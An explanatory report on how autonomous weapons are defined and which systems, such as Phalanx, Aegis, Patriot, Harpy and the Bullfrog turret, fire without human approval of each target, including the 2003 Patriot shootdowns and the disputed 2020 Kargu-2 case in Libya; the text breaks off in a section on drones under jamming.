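# Automated weapons release and AI control over lethal force: what is and is not publicly known

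## What does it mean for a machine to release a weapon?

Weapons release means committing a weapon to an attack by firing, launching or dropping it, or by letting it strike when it is already in flight. In most attacks, a person performs or orders this act with a particular target in mind. An autonomous weapon system, once a person activates it, selects a target and attacks it without anyone approving the strike. Guns that shoot down incoming missiles have worked this way for decades. The question of whether a machine is releasing the weapon now also arises for drones with onboard image-recognition software and for programs that propose targets to officers.

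States have discussed the subject in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reported that they agreed in November 2026 to continue for another two years. They remain divided over whether new rules should be legally binding. Part of the difficulty is that governments, the Red Cross, arms makers and analysts define "autonomous" differently, so whether a minister is right to promise that a human stays in control may depend on the definition used.

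### One attack, step by step

When a drone unit attacks a tank, it follows a sequence of steps that military writers call a kill chain. They divide it in various ways, but eight steps are enough to separate the jobs that matter for the definitions.

| Step | What a machine can do | What a person may still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Detect objects with cameras, radar, microphones or satellites, and merge the feeds into one map | Where to search, and for how long |
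| Identify | Match a shape, heat pattern or radio signal to a stored profile | Whether the match is right, and whether the object is military |
| Track | Keep a sensor on the object as it moves | Whether to keep watching or let it go |
| Select | Pick one object out of several, or rank them | Which object to attack, or which kind of object the machine may attack |
| Approve | Check the attack against preset limits of area, time and target type | Whether the attack is lawful and worth its risk to civilians |
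| Release | Fire as soon as the set conditions hold | Whether to fire, wait or hold back |
| Guide | Steer to the target, even without a radio link | Whether to abort or divert, as long as a link exists |
| Assess | Compare images from before and after | Whether the attack worked, and whether to strike again |

In Ukraine, people still do much of this work. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the crew of a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera. Hitting a target with one drone takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, an operator watches sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer prepares the payload and a commander decides whether to engage.

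A weapon can automate most of the rows in the table without anyone calling it autonomous. The contested rows are selection, approval and release. When people handle them, each is a separate step: someone selects a particular tank, someone with authority approves the strike, and someone fires. An autonomous weapon combines all three in one computation. *Target profiles* (Moyes 2020), a paper for the disarmament group Article 36, describes the process as a chain: sensors produce data, a program checks the data against set conditions, and the weapon applies force if the data meet them. The chain runs inside an "envelope" of time and space in which no person takes part.

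When a machine releases a weapon, a person has still made a decision, but earlier and in more general terms. A drone crew approves a strike on a particular tank, while a commander who activates an autonomous weapon might approve strikes on any tank in a valley for the next hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) worries about this loss of detail. *من يقرر إطلاق النار؟* ("Who decides to fire?"), in the newspaper Al Bayan (2026), reports the ICRC's position that whoever launches the weapon may know what type of target it searches for without knowing whom it will hit or when. A fighter can also drop his rifle and surrender within seconds. The law then protects him, but recognising the surrender may require understanding a gesture in its context.

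A common shorthand describes a person's role in an attack. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human *on* the loop, a person watches and can stop it. A human is *out* of the loop when no person can intervene in time. Public promises often use these terms, but US policy on autonomous weapons does not. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the policy's 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the policy, and the revised text does not contain it either.

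### Where the official definitions draw the line

That US policy is Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the US government since 2025) issued in 2012. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), has the most detailed glossary of any public text. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further ...". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the 2012 version had said "human operator", but the omission changes little because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

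An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system, like other autonomous weapons, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. It is designed so that operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon malfunctions.

A semi-autonomous weapon system "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The system may perform tasks such as acquiring, tracking and identifying possible targets, alerting an operator to them, timing the shot and homing in on the target, as long as the operator keeps the decision to select. A "specific target group" means a particular formation of enemy tanks or a particular flight of aircraft, not a general class of target or a type, such as one model of tank.

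One drone can meet both definitions, because a weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets and semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only targets an operator has selected. The directive resolves this overlap by exempting a semi-autonomous weapon from the special senior review for autonomous weapons if the Pentagon does not intend it to work autonomously in any mode.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) classes a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, the machine both selects targets and attacks them. The report calls these the "critical functions". A weapon that only flies or navigates by itself does not meet this definition.

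The newest text is a report that the group of governmental experts working under the CCW adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25 contains a working characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems. According to the Italian Foreign Ministry (2026), all 128 member states thereby agreed on the basic elements of a definition. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), covers weapons and other technology joined into a "functionally integrated combination" that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening. A system still counts if a person set the parameters of its targets. The legal scholar Sari (2026) quotes a more recent wording by the group's chair, in which the person who does not intervene is "a human operating the system". According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Nigeria's delegate used almost the same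 words for paragraph 25 during the negotiations.

Hours before the adoption, the chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript of that session, he said that the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered proposals framed in those terms and had not adopted them. He also distinguished a "specific group of targets", which the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. A system that chooses within a class still fits the characterization. The Pentagon draws a very similar distinction between a particular formation and a type of tank.

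The ICRC had urged states to keep the draft paragraph intact, and ICRC (2026) calls it a "workable and principled definition". But the Geneva wording lists three functions, while the Pentagon and ICRC definitions list two, and states disagreed over the extra verb, "identify". Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, record that India, Japan and Singapore wanted it included, partly for fear that the group's work would otherwise spread to guided missiles. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and most others thought that selecting already includes identifying, and that the extra word could narrow the scope too far.

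A larger difference is whether a weapon is classified by its capability or its intended use. Suppose a drone can select and strike targets alone, but its army's rules require an operator to confirm each one. The Pentagon could class the drone as semi-autonomous if it intended to use it only that way. On the chair's reading of the Geneva text, the drone would fall within the text's scope because of its capability. Türkiye recorded its view that the paragraph is descriptive and does not prejudge future understandings, so no government has to reclassify any weapon because of it.

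### Four cases

When a soldier marks a tank and fires a homing missile at it, the soldier selects the target and releases the weapon, and the missile only guides itself. The directive lists such "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous, and the ICRC and Geneva texts lead to the same conclusion because a person chose the tank. The classification is less clear for a missile that locks on after launch. Its seeker switches on late in the flight and can lock on to anything in its view, an area the directive calls the "acquisition basket". The missile still counts as semi-autonomous because crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that only the chosen tank is in the basket at that moment, though nothing in the missile guarantees this. If a crew fires the same missile into a valley where there might be tanks, the missile selects the target.

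A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is autonomous under all three texts, though it is old and defensive and few people object to it. The crew switches it on, radar picks up an object, a computer checks its speed and course, and the gun fires. Under the Pentagon's definition it is operator-supervised, because the crew can stop it. It performs both of the ICRC's critical functions. In Geneva, its defensive purpose would not exclude it, given the chair's statement. The word "lethal" leaves a small doubt, since the gun hits missiles and not people. Bruun and colleagues report that China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on that word while most states wanted it removed. Under the 2025 compromise wording, reproduced in Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a system is not excluded merely because its use can damage objects without killing anyone. The crew's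 supervision can be very limited, since a missile may leave them a few seconds to act and the definition of an operator-supervised weapon sets no minimum time.

A drone may lose its radio link after its operator has marked a target. The drone is still semi-autonomous because the operator selected the target, and it steers itself over the last stretch, which is called terminal guidance. But nobody can call it back. The phrases "in the loop" and "out of the loop" describe this case badly, because a person was in the loop for the selection and out of it for everything afterward. The Department of Defense directive requires a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within the intended time and area to break it off or ask an operator for more input. A drone without a link cannot ask, so it would have to break off. If the drone loses sight of its target and searches for another one like it, it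 becomes autonomous, perhaps without any change in its software that an outsider could see.

Groups of targets make this harder. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security policy journal *Just Security*, gives an example. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but by the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. The question is whether the drones may hunt for single tanks nearby that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person selected the group, but it no longer exists in the form that person saw, and the directive has no rule on how closely a group's members must stay together.

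In the last case, a decision-support system that is not part of a weapon ranks possible targets, and an officer approves the list in a few seconds per name. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapon systems, and even a weapon that points out possible targets to an operator can still count as semi-autonomous. The ICRC account in Al Bayan likewise leaves the decision with the operator when the operator chooses the target and orders the fire. Formally, then, a person selected every target, though none of the definitions sets a minimum for how long that person must look or what they must know.

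The law of war requires attackers to verify their targets, not just approve them. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* observes that an operator who preselects a target can complete every part of that duty before anyone deploys the weapon. But an officer with only a few seconds to decide may select a target, as the definitions use the term, without verifying anything. This seems to be the most serious gap in the existing vocabulary, because these are the cases where a government can most easily claim human control.

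### Why "AI" and "autonomous" are different things

None of the three definitions depends on AI. They concern who selects and who engages targets, and Nigeria praised the Geneva paragraph for being technologically neutral. Moyes's middle step, the analysis, can be a learned image classifier or a fixed rule about speed and heading that an engineer wrote forty years ago. Israel's Harpy drone could detect, attack and destroy radar transmitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security considers it arguably autonomous by the Pentagon's test. A landmine needs neither a computer nor an operator to explode under a soldier or a child. The directive excludes mines by name, but this is a choice about scope and has little to do with how mines work.

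Many military uses of AI do not involve firing a weapon. Bruun and colleagues use "AI" broadly, for computing techniques that solve problems that once required human cognition, such as vision or language. That includes a program that summarises intercepted messages but cannot fire a weapon. A drone may also use AI to navigate while its pilot makes every decision about force. The Department of Defense distinguishes AI from autonomy in its drafting, setting additional requirements for autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that incorporate AI.

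A fixed rule works where there are few kinds of target and they stand out clearly from their surroundings, as a missile does over open sea. AI still matters because learned recognition lets a machine try to pick out a truck in a village, where mistakes do more harm. According to Anews, AI may also make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain, depending on its design and use.

### The 2026 dispute over the definitions

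A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, known as NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. CSIS wants the update to cover the software that directs a weapon as well as the weapon itself. It argues that the existing definition is based on function, selecting and engaging targets, and so should apply to a program as readily as to a munition, though people still picture a flying weapon. CSIS would have the definition cover any agent, whether "embodied in a munition or running as the software that commands one", that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once activated.

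CSIS also has practical reasons. By its figures, drones carry out roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. No army can keep finding up to six people for each drone, so the coordinating software will take over more of their work, and CSIS expects it to soon select and engage targets without an operator. The memorandum also requires that people be able to monitor and correct AI systems as well as munitions. A directive that covers only the munition would leave the software that chooses the target outside the Pentagon's assurance rules for weapons.

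This is persuasive for software wired directly to weapons, but less so for the wider version that CSIS also offers, under which the directive would cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill. That would include programs that translate phone calls or schedule ammunition deliveries, leaving reviewers less attention for the systems that fire. The terms for autonomy are also imprecise. CSIS's paper states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and some pages later that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems".

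Just Security would keep the Pentagon's three categories but tighten them. It argues that they are already based on the right criterion, judgment over targets, and that problems arise when people confuse them with looser terms or stretch them to sell products. It roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. It asks the Pentagon to specify how narrowly a "specific target group" must be defined and where "agentic warfare" belongs, which is Scale AI's term for AI agents that plan and carry out military actions in several steps. Keeping the categories stable would help legislators, companies and foreign governments hold the Pentagon to terms they already know. But Just Security concedes that autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, and definitions built around a single weapon would then be harder to apply.

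Both positions keep "select and engage" as the test, so they are closer than their titles suggest. The Geneva draft suggests a workable middle position because it refers to a combination of weapons and components that function as one. Software and a drone would form a single autonomous system when no person stands between them, and a translation program would be excluded. Neither proposal resolves the case of the hurried officer. CSIS's definition still requires the absence of human intervention, and a click after a few seconds counts as intervention.

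### Possible, built, fielded, authorised, used

Anduril, a US arms maker, has marketed its Altius drones with an "operator on the loop", and Just Security describes them as able to run a whole mission alone. In a 2023 interview, the company's chief executive said an operator still makes the final call on each target. Both statements can be true, because one concerns what the drones can do and the other concerns how they are operated. A function may be *possible* with known engineering, *built* into a product, *fielded* by an armed force, *authorised* by rules, or *used* by a unit in an attack. In the Department of Defense glossary, fielding means making something available for operational use, outside tests and exercises.

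Public statements often cover only one of these. A firm's brochure describes what it has built, and a ministry's policy document describes what it permits. Just Security interprets the US directive as not authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapons at present and knows of no report to the contrary, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said that it does not deploy them. Anews notes that even when a strike is publicly known, the available information does not always show how far a person was involved.

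## Which weapons are openly acknowledged to fire without a human decision on each target?

Most of the weapons openly acknowledged to fire without a human decision on each target are defensive, and many are decades old. They protect warships, troops, cities or individual tanks from threats that arrive too fast for a person to judge each one. The main offensive example is Israel's Harpy, which attacks radars. Some owners and makers disclose more than others. The US military lists firing among the automatic functions of its ship gun, while some makers advertise an "autonomous" gun without stating whether a person has to approve the shot.

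### Ship guns and Aegis

The Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first put on a ship in 1980 as a last defence against missiles and aircraft. It has its own search and tracking radars, so it can work without the ship's other systems. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *MK-15 Phalanx CIWS* lists 24 allied nations among its users. According to the U.S. Navy's fact file, *MK 15* (2021), the gun automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. The newest version adds an electro-optical sensor for small boats, helicopters and drones. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, an older text on a Pentagon website about the 1991 Gulf War, lists firing and ceasing fire among the automatic functions.

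The Navy's fact file does not give the speeds, headings or distances at which the computer judges a radar track to be a threat, or describe how the crew stops the gun. At the published rate of 4,500 rounds a minute, a magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds. The Navy calls Phalanx the only deployed gun of its kind that performs the whole sequence by itself. That seems to conflict with Thales's marketing of its Dutch-built Goalkeeper gun as completely automatic.

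Aegis, a much larger system, links the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. The U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as an automated system that runs "from detection to kill" and can track more than 100 targets at once. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, during an engagement the radar detects a threat, computers merge data from several sensors into one track, and human operators select a weapon.

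The US military specification *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which sets out what ships' combat-system manuals must contain and is not specific to Aegis, requires them to describe air defence in both "automatic and semiautomatic modes". It also mentions a function for entering "doctrine", meaning rules that adjust and select the system's automated reactions to threats. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2012 directive, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Aegis has a setting called Auto-Special, in which the ship launches missiles at anything that fits the doctrine unless the crew uses a switch that blocks firing. Officers therefore write the firing rules before the attack, and the rules may differ from one patrol to the next.

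### Patriot

Patriot has been the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles since the early 1980s. Its radar tracks airborne objects, and its software sorts them into classes, including aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar emissions. This sorting matters a great deal because a battery has far less time to deal with a missile than with an aircraft.

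John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, explained its two modes in a 2017 essay for CNAS, a Washington think tank. In semi-automatic mode, the computer gives the crew more help than earlier systems did, but an operator remains in the loop. Automatic mode, he wrote, was a significant jump in capability. Patriot also has a much longer range than a ship's gun, so it covers airspace that friendly aircraft may be using.

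### Tanks, radars and a guarded border

Active protection systems do for a tank roughly what Phalanx does for a ship. Trophy, made by the Israeli company Rafael, has small radars around the vehicle that detect an incoming rocket or missile. The system fires a burst of projectiles to destroy it only if a computer calculates that it will hit. The flight may last less than a second, so nobody in the tank has time to approve the interception. The crew can switch the system off beforehand, for instance when soldiers are walking alongside, because the burst and the exploding rocket can injure people nearby.

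The Harpy is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area while searching for a target. Israel Aerospace Industries markets it as an autonomous weapon. Before launch, a crew programs where it should fly and which radar signals it should attack. The Harpy then searches with a passive receiver and dives into a transmitter whose signal matches. The original version is usually described as having no link through which an operator could approve or cancel the dive, while a later relative, the Harop, sends back video and lets a person decide. According to public descriptions, the Harpy therefore allows less human intervention than any other weapon discussed here. Its targets are limited to radar transmitters, but it cannot identify people near them.

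Accounts differ on whether South Korea's SGR-A1 sentry gun can fire without a human order. Samsung Techwin built it in the 2000s to watch the border with North Korea, and it detects and tracks people with cameras, heat sensors and a laser rangefinder. Some early accounts described an automatic firing mode. A company spokesman said in 2010 that the gun could watch automatically but could not fire automatically, and that a person had to give the order. Both descriptions could be accurate if the gun had an automatic mode that the army chose not to use, or if the early accounts referred to a prototype. Outsiders cannot tell whether either explanation is right without the software or the operating manual.

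### Bullfrog

On 20 July 2026 the Texas company Allen Control Systems announced that the US Marine Corps had selected its Bullfrog, a robotic mount that turns an ordinary machine gun into a counter-drone weapon. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Marines will add the version with the 7.62-millimetre M240 gun to an air-defence system carried on two all-terrain vehicles, one for command and the other for electronic warfare. The gun is a fallback for drones that jamming does not stop, including those that fly without a radio link. *Marine Corps Pairs Autonomous M240 Turret w/ Expeditionary Air Defense* (Eric B) puts the prototype contract at $6.2 million and describes passive electro-optical sensors, which emit no signal for an enemy to detect, and onboard AI that processes their data.

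Accounts of who decides to fire disagree:

- Army Recognition's *US Turns to AI-Powered Bullfrog Turret to Address Growing Threat*, on a demonstration in August 2024, describes a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous mode, with a human in the loop or on the loop.
- Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*, describes a person who presses a button to fire. The company's position then was that it automated the aiming and that humans kept full control.
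- Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, calls the gun fully autonomous, with a human on the loop.
- Eric B mentions autonomous and semi-autonomous modes but adds that an operator authorises every engagement.

If these writers use the terms in their usual sense, only the semi-autonomous mode needs a person's approval for each target. In Eric B's version, "autonomous mode" would mean that the weapon searches and aims without help. When the company announced the Marine Corps selection, it called the Bullfrog an autonomous weapon system but did not mention who approves fire, so the announcement does not settle the question.

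TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* reports that the company's footage shows the gun switching from objects in the air to targets on the ground. The company replied that the Bullfrog can identify and target people but cannot engage them autonomously without human oversight, and that it has "robust software protections" against doing so. "Oversight" could mean approving each shot or merely watching. An update could also remove the software protections, so the statement is better evidence of how the company configures the gun than of what the hardware could do.

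Press reports agree that a person authorises each shot by the Marine Corps version, though they appear to rely on the company for this. If the reports are right, the weapon is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* places it among fielded autonomous weapons because it detects and tracks targets and aims automatically. But a gun that aims itself and fires only when a person authorises it does not meet the Pentagon definition that the article quotes. Military Times' *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand* (2026) describes video of the barrel adjusting and firing with no one's finger near the trigger, but an operator could have been pressing a button elsewhere.

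UNN's *American engineers integrated the autonomous Bullfrog turret onto the Ukrainian Magura V7* reports that the Bullfrog has also been fitted to an unmanned boat, where the operator gives only the final command to open fire. The article also describes future marine robots that would neutralise threats "without constant human intervention". Readers can easily confuse the two descriptions, but only the first involves a person approving each shot.

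### Why these weapons drew little objection

Diplomats and campaigners have mostly criticized weapons other than ships' defensive guns. These guns fire at missiles and aircraft, usually over open water, for a few seconds at a time, and the crew on board can switch them off. The US military exempts supervised defensive systems like these from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need.

JURIST quotes conditions that the chair of the Geneva talks drew up in April 2026. States should operate autonomous weapons under a responsible chain of command, be able to anticipate their effects, keep them from significantly changing their own missions, confine them to a defined perimeter, and be able to deactivate them in time. A warship with a Phalanx can plausibly claim to meet all of these conditions. A Harpy flies within a programmed area, but if nobody can recall it, the condition that it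 can be "deactivated in a timely manner" means little after launch.

The kind of target seems to matter more than any of these conditions. The SGR-A1 sentry gun stood in a fixed place, facing a strip of land that civilians may not enter, and soldiers supervised it. It was more confined and more closely supervised than the Harpy, which can roam over enemy territory. Yet the SGR-A1 became a standard example in the debate over "killer robots", and the obvious difference is that it pointed at people. The Bullfrog attracted similar attention after footage showed it aiming at the ground.

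JURIST's own proposal, which is stricter than the chair's list, would require a person to have direct control of an autonomous weapon at all times and be able to intervene. Applied literally, this would rule out automatic fire against incoming missiles, which exists because people react too slowly. A less demanding standard, under which a person must have "sufficient time" to intervene, would rule out active protection on tanks for the same reason. People control these weapons mainly by deciding when to switch them on and what they may treat as a threat. Whether supervision adds much after that depends on the people doing it, and Patriot's record in 2003 gives some evidence on this.

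### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. On 23 March 2003 a battery destroyed a British Tornado that the system had classified as an anti-radiation missile. On 2 April another battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 classified as a ballistic missile. On 24 March, a US F-16 pilot noticed a radar tracking him and fired a missile at it, damaging the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the battery's crew had taken cover from mortar fire and left it on automatic, but the official summary does not confirm this.

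The Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory committee to the US Secretary of Defense, described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic" and its operators as trained to trust the software. The board thought this suited a heavy missile attack, but in the 2003 Iraq war Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems also shared little data, so a battery could be "very much alone". The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

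The flight numbers help explain how a fairly accurate system can still be dangerous. If each flight counts as one chance for a mistake, two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is a rate of about one in 20,000, though this is rough because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. But US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the campaign, and two of them, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Enemy missiles were so rare that even a very low error rate produced a large share of wrong engagements. Press accounts sometimes give a higher figure, such as the three in 12 in *PATRIOT = H.A.L.?* (2004), which reports on a *60 Minutes* investigation. That figure probably includes the F-16 incident, even though Patriot did not shoot that aircraft down.

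Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Army researchers to investigate what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot crews. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced the problem to years of decisions. Designers had automated functions without working out what was left for the operators to do, or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, its units came to prize reacting quickly and trusting the system without question. Crews practised routine drills, and inexperienced soldiers often held the key positions. The Army's board of inquiry concluded that the system was too lethal for crews with such limited training.

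A British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile were very broad, based on the many types found around the world. The descending Tornado met these criteria, which triggered the engagement. The board also thought the aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The operator therefore saw the Tornado classified as an anti-radiation missile, as the software's criteria required.

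Some causes remain unclear. Robert Riggs, a television reporter with a Patriot unit, said that crews' screens sometimes showed incoming missiles that did not exist. Postol's *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* suggests that two similar radars tracking the same aircraft could create such "ghost" targets. The Defense Science Board found that the data were often insufficient to determine the exact causes.

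The Defense Science Board's summary does not state which mode each Patriot battery was in when it fired, so these incidents cannot be described simply as machines firing without people. In the days after the F-16 incident, Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, expected investigators to examine the automated engagement mode as a possible cause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. Hawley attributes the incidents to operators relying too heavily on the machine's recommendations, which can happen in either mode. The incidents are therefore good evidence that a supervisor trained to trust a system may not catch its mistakes, but they do not show how a better-trained crew, or one working without automation, would have done against the missiles. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth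 probably so, and no missile that Patriot engaged caused damage or casualties among coalition forces.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter while the ship was fighting small Iranian boats. Captain Will Rogers authorised the missiles, so a person decided on this target.

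Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's investigation, compared the crew's reports with the data that Aegis recorded. The airliner was climbing and transmitting a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending toward the ship, and one had associated it with a military code. Fogarty attributed the errors mainly to stress and to the crew's expectation of an attack, and found that Aegis had worked as designed. But the large displays in front of the commanders did not show altitude, so someone had to read it from a smaller screen and compare the numbers over time to tell whether the aircraft was climbing.

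The Vincennes case shows that human approval of each target can fail even when accurate information is available. It is sometimes also used as an argument for automation, because the computer had the right data and the crew misread it, but it does not show that automation would have prevented the attack. Aegis had recorded the correct altitude but had not identified the aircraft as civilian. Whether an automatic mode would have held fire depends on the doctrine the officers would have entered, and a rule based on an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship might have produced the same result. The Patriot crews made a different error, which was to accept a wrong classification from the machine. A rule that only requires a person to approve the attack does not guard against either error.

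### What remains unpublished

The public knows most about these weapons when something has gone wrong, and even then sees only part of the record. The full Defense Science Board report on Patriot is classified, as are the Army inquiry reports from which Hawley quotes a few phrases. In its published history of Patriot in the Iraq war, the Army reaffirmed that the system destroyed every missile it engaged. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army did not fully explain why Patriot failed to target several others.

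Error rates are also secret or incomplete. The Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, issued a classified report on a new version of Patriot in April 2018. Its public summary lists improvements to identify aircraft better and reduce false tracks, so the Army was still working on both problems 15 years after the shootdowns. The summary does not show how much progress the Army had made. For Aegis, the same office's account of tests in 2017 lists a demonstration against a group of supersonic sea-skimming missiles and a test that failed because of faults in the target and the ship. These results do not show how often Aegis makes mistaken engagements in service.

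The Bullfrog's published accuracy figure, reported by Army Recognition, is a false-negative rate below 2 percent, meaning the gun fails to recognise fewer than 2 in 100 real drones. The article doesn't give a false-positive rate, which would measure how often the gun mistakes something harmless for a threat, the kind of error behind the Patriot shootdowns. Buyers may have that figure. Some details are under contract restrictions. For example, Roaten reports in *US Army to test C-UAS auto turret for combat vehicles* that the Army would not let the company name the five vehicles chosen for tests.

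Records of normal use would be more informative than accident reports because they would include the times when an operator stopped an engagement or the system correctly ignored an airliner. Neither the Navy's fact file on Phalanx nor the Defense Science Board's summary on Patriot includes such records or the number of hours crews spend in automatic mode, so outsiders can't tell whether crews use that mode routinely or only in emergencies.

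## Have drones chosen and killed people on their own?

No public evidence proves that a drone has selected and killed a person on its own, though it may well have happened. A 2021 UN report led to claims that it happened in Libya, and a Ukrainian drone developer said in June 2026 that a Ukrainian unit had done it about two years earlier. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that finish an attack after losing contact with their pilots, and press reports often confuse these with drones that look for their own targets. An attack drone is usually destroyed in its own strike, along with any record it carried, whereas ship guns and Patriot batteries have crews beside them who can later explain what happened.

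### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, Turkish-backed forces of Libya's Tripoli government drove back the army of the eastern commander Khalifa Haftar. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo for the Security Council, wrote in paragraph 63 of its report that unmanned combat aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. The Panel also mentioned other loitering munitions.

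In the next sentence, the one that made news, the Panel stated that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition" and called this "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability".

The passage describes how the weapon was set up, not what it did in any particular attack, and it gives no date, place or victim for a Kargu-2 strike. The word "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or a remotely piloted aircraft hit a given convoy. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have had one, and KPBS (2021) reported that the Kargu-2 can also be flown manually. Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots* (2021) and the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the Panel had not established that anyone died.

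Some readers thought the next paragraph of the Panel's report filled this gap. The Verge, in an article the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook, took it to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones. But the Panel's sentence about casualties begins with "These", directly after a mention of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems. It then describes using "these" in a passive mode to avoid jamming, which only makes sense for the Pantsirs. The casualties were therefore most likely air-defence vehicles, and the Panel attributed their loss to piloted aircraft and autonomous weapons together.

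The Panel published little of its evidence on this point. Its two sentences on autonomous weapons have no footnote, only a reference to an infographic on the Kargu-2. A footnote shortly before them lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission, published research, the Panel's own analysis and social media commentary, but does not link any of them to the Kargu-2. In a separate table, the Panel recorded Turkey's transfer of the weapon to Libya as a breach of the embargo, which it identified on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. The Panel's finding that the Kargu-2 reached Libya is therefore firmer than anything it wrote about the weapon's use there.

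Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* reports that STM, the maker, denied that the drone could strike autonomously. But The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* cites STM's description of a drone that uses machine learning to select and engage targets. Both statements could be accurate if the software only picks out objects on a screen and an operator orders the attack. STM also had a commercial reason to advertise autonomy before the UN report and a diplomatic reason to play it down afterwards.

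The settings loaded into a Kargu-2 that spring, or testimony from one of its crews, could show whether operators let the drone search for targets. To prove an autonomous killing, investigators would also have to link such a flight to a particular death. Nobody has published either kind of evidence.

### How a drone finishes an attack under jamming

The pilot of a first-person-view drone depends on one radio signal that carries video from the drone and another that carries steering commands to it. A jammer near the target drowns out both with noise on the same frequencies. Even without jamming, the link often fails in the last seconds because the drone drops behind trees, buildings or the curve of the earth. Many drones used to miss when they lost the link.

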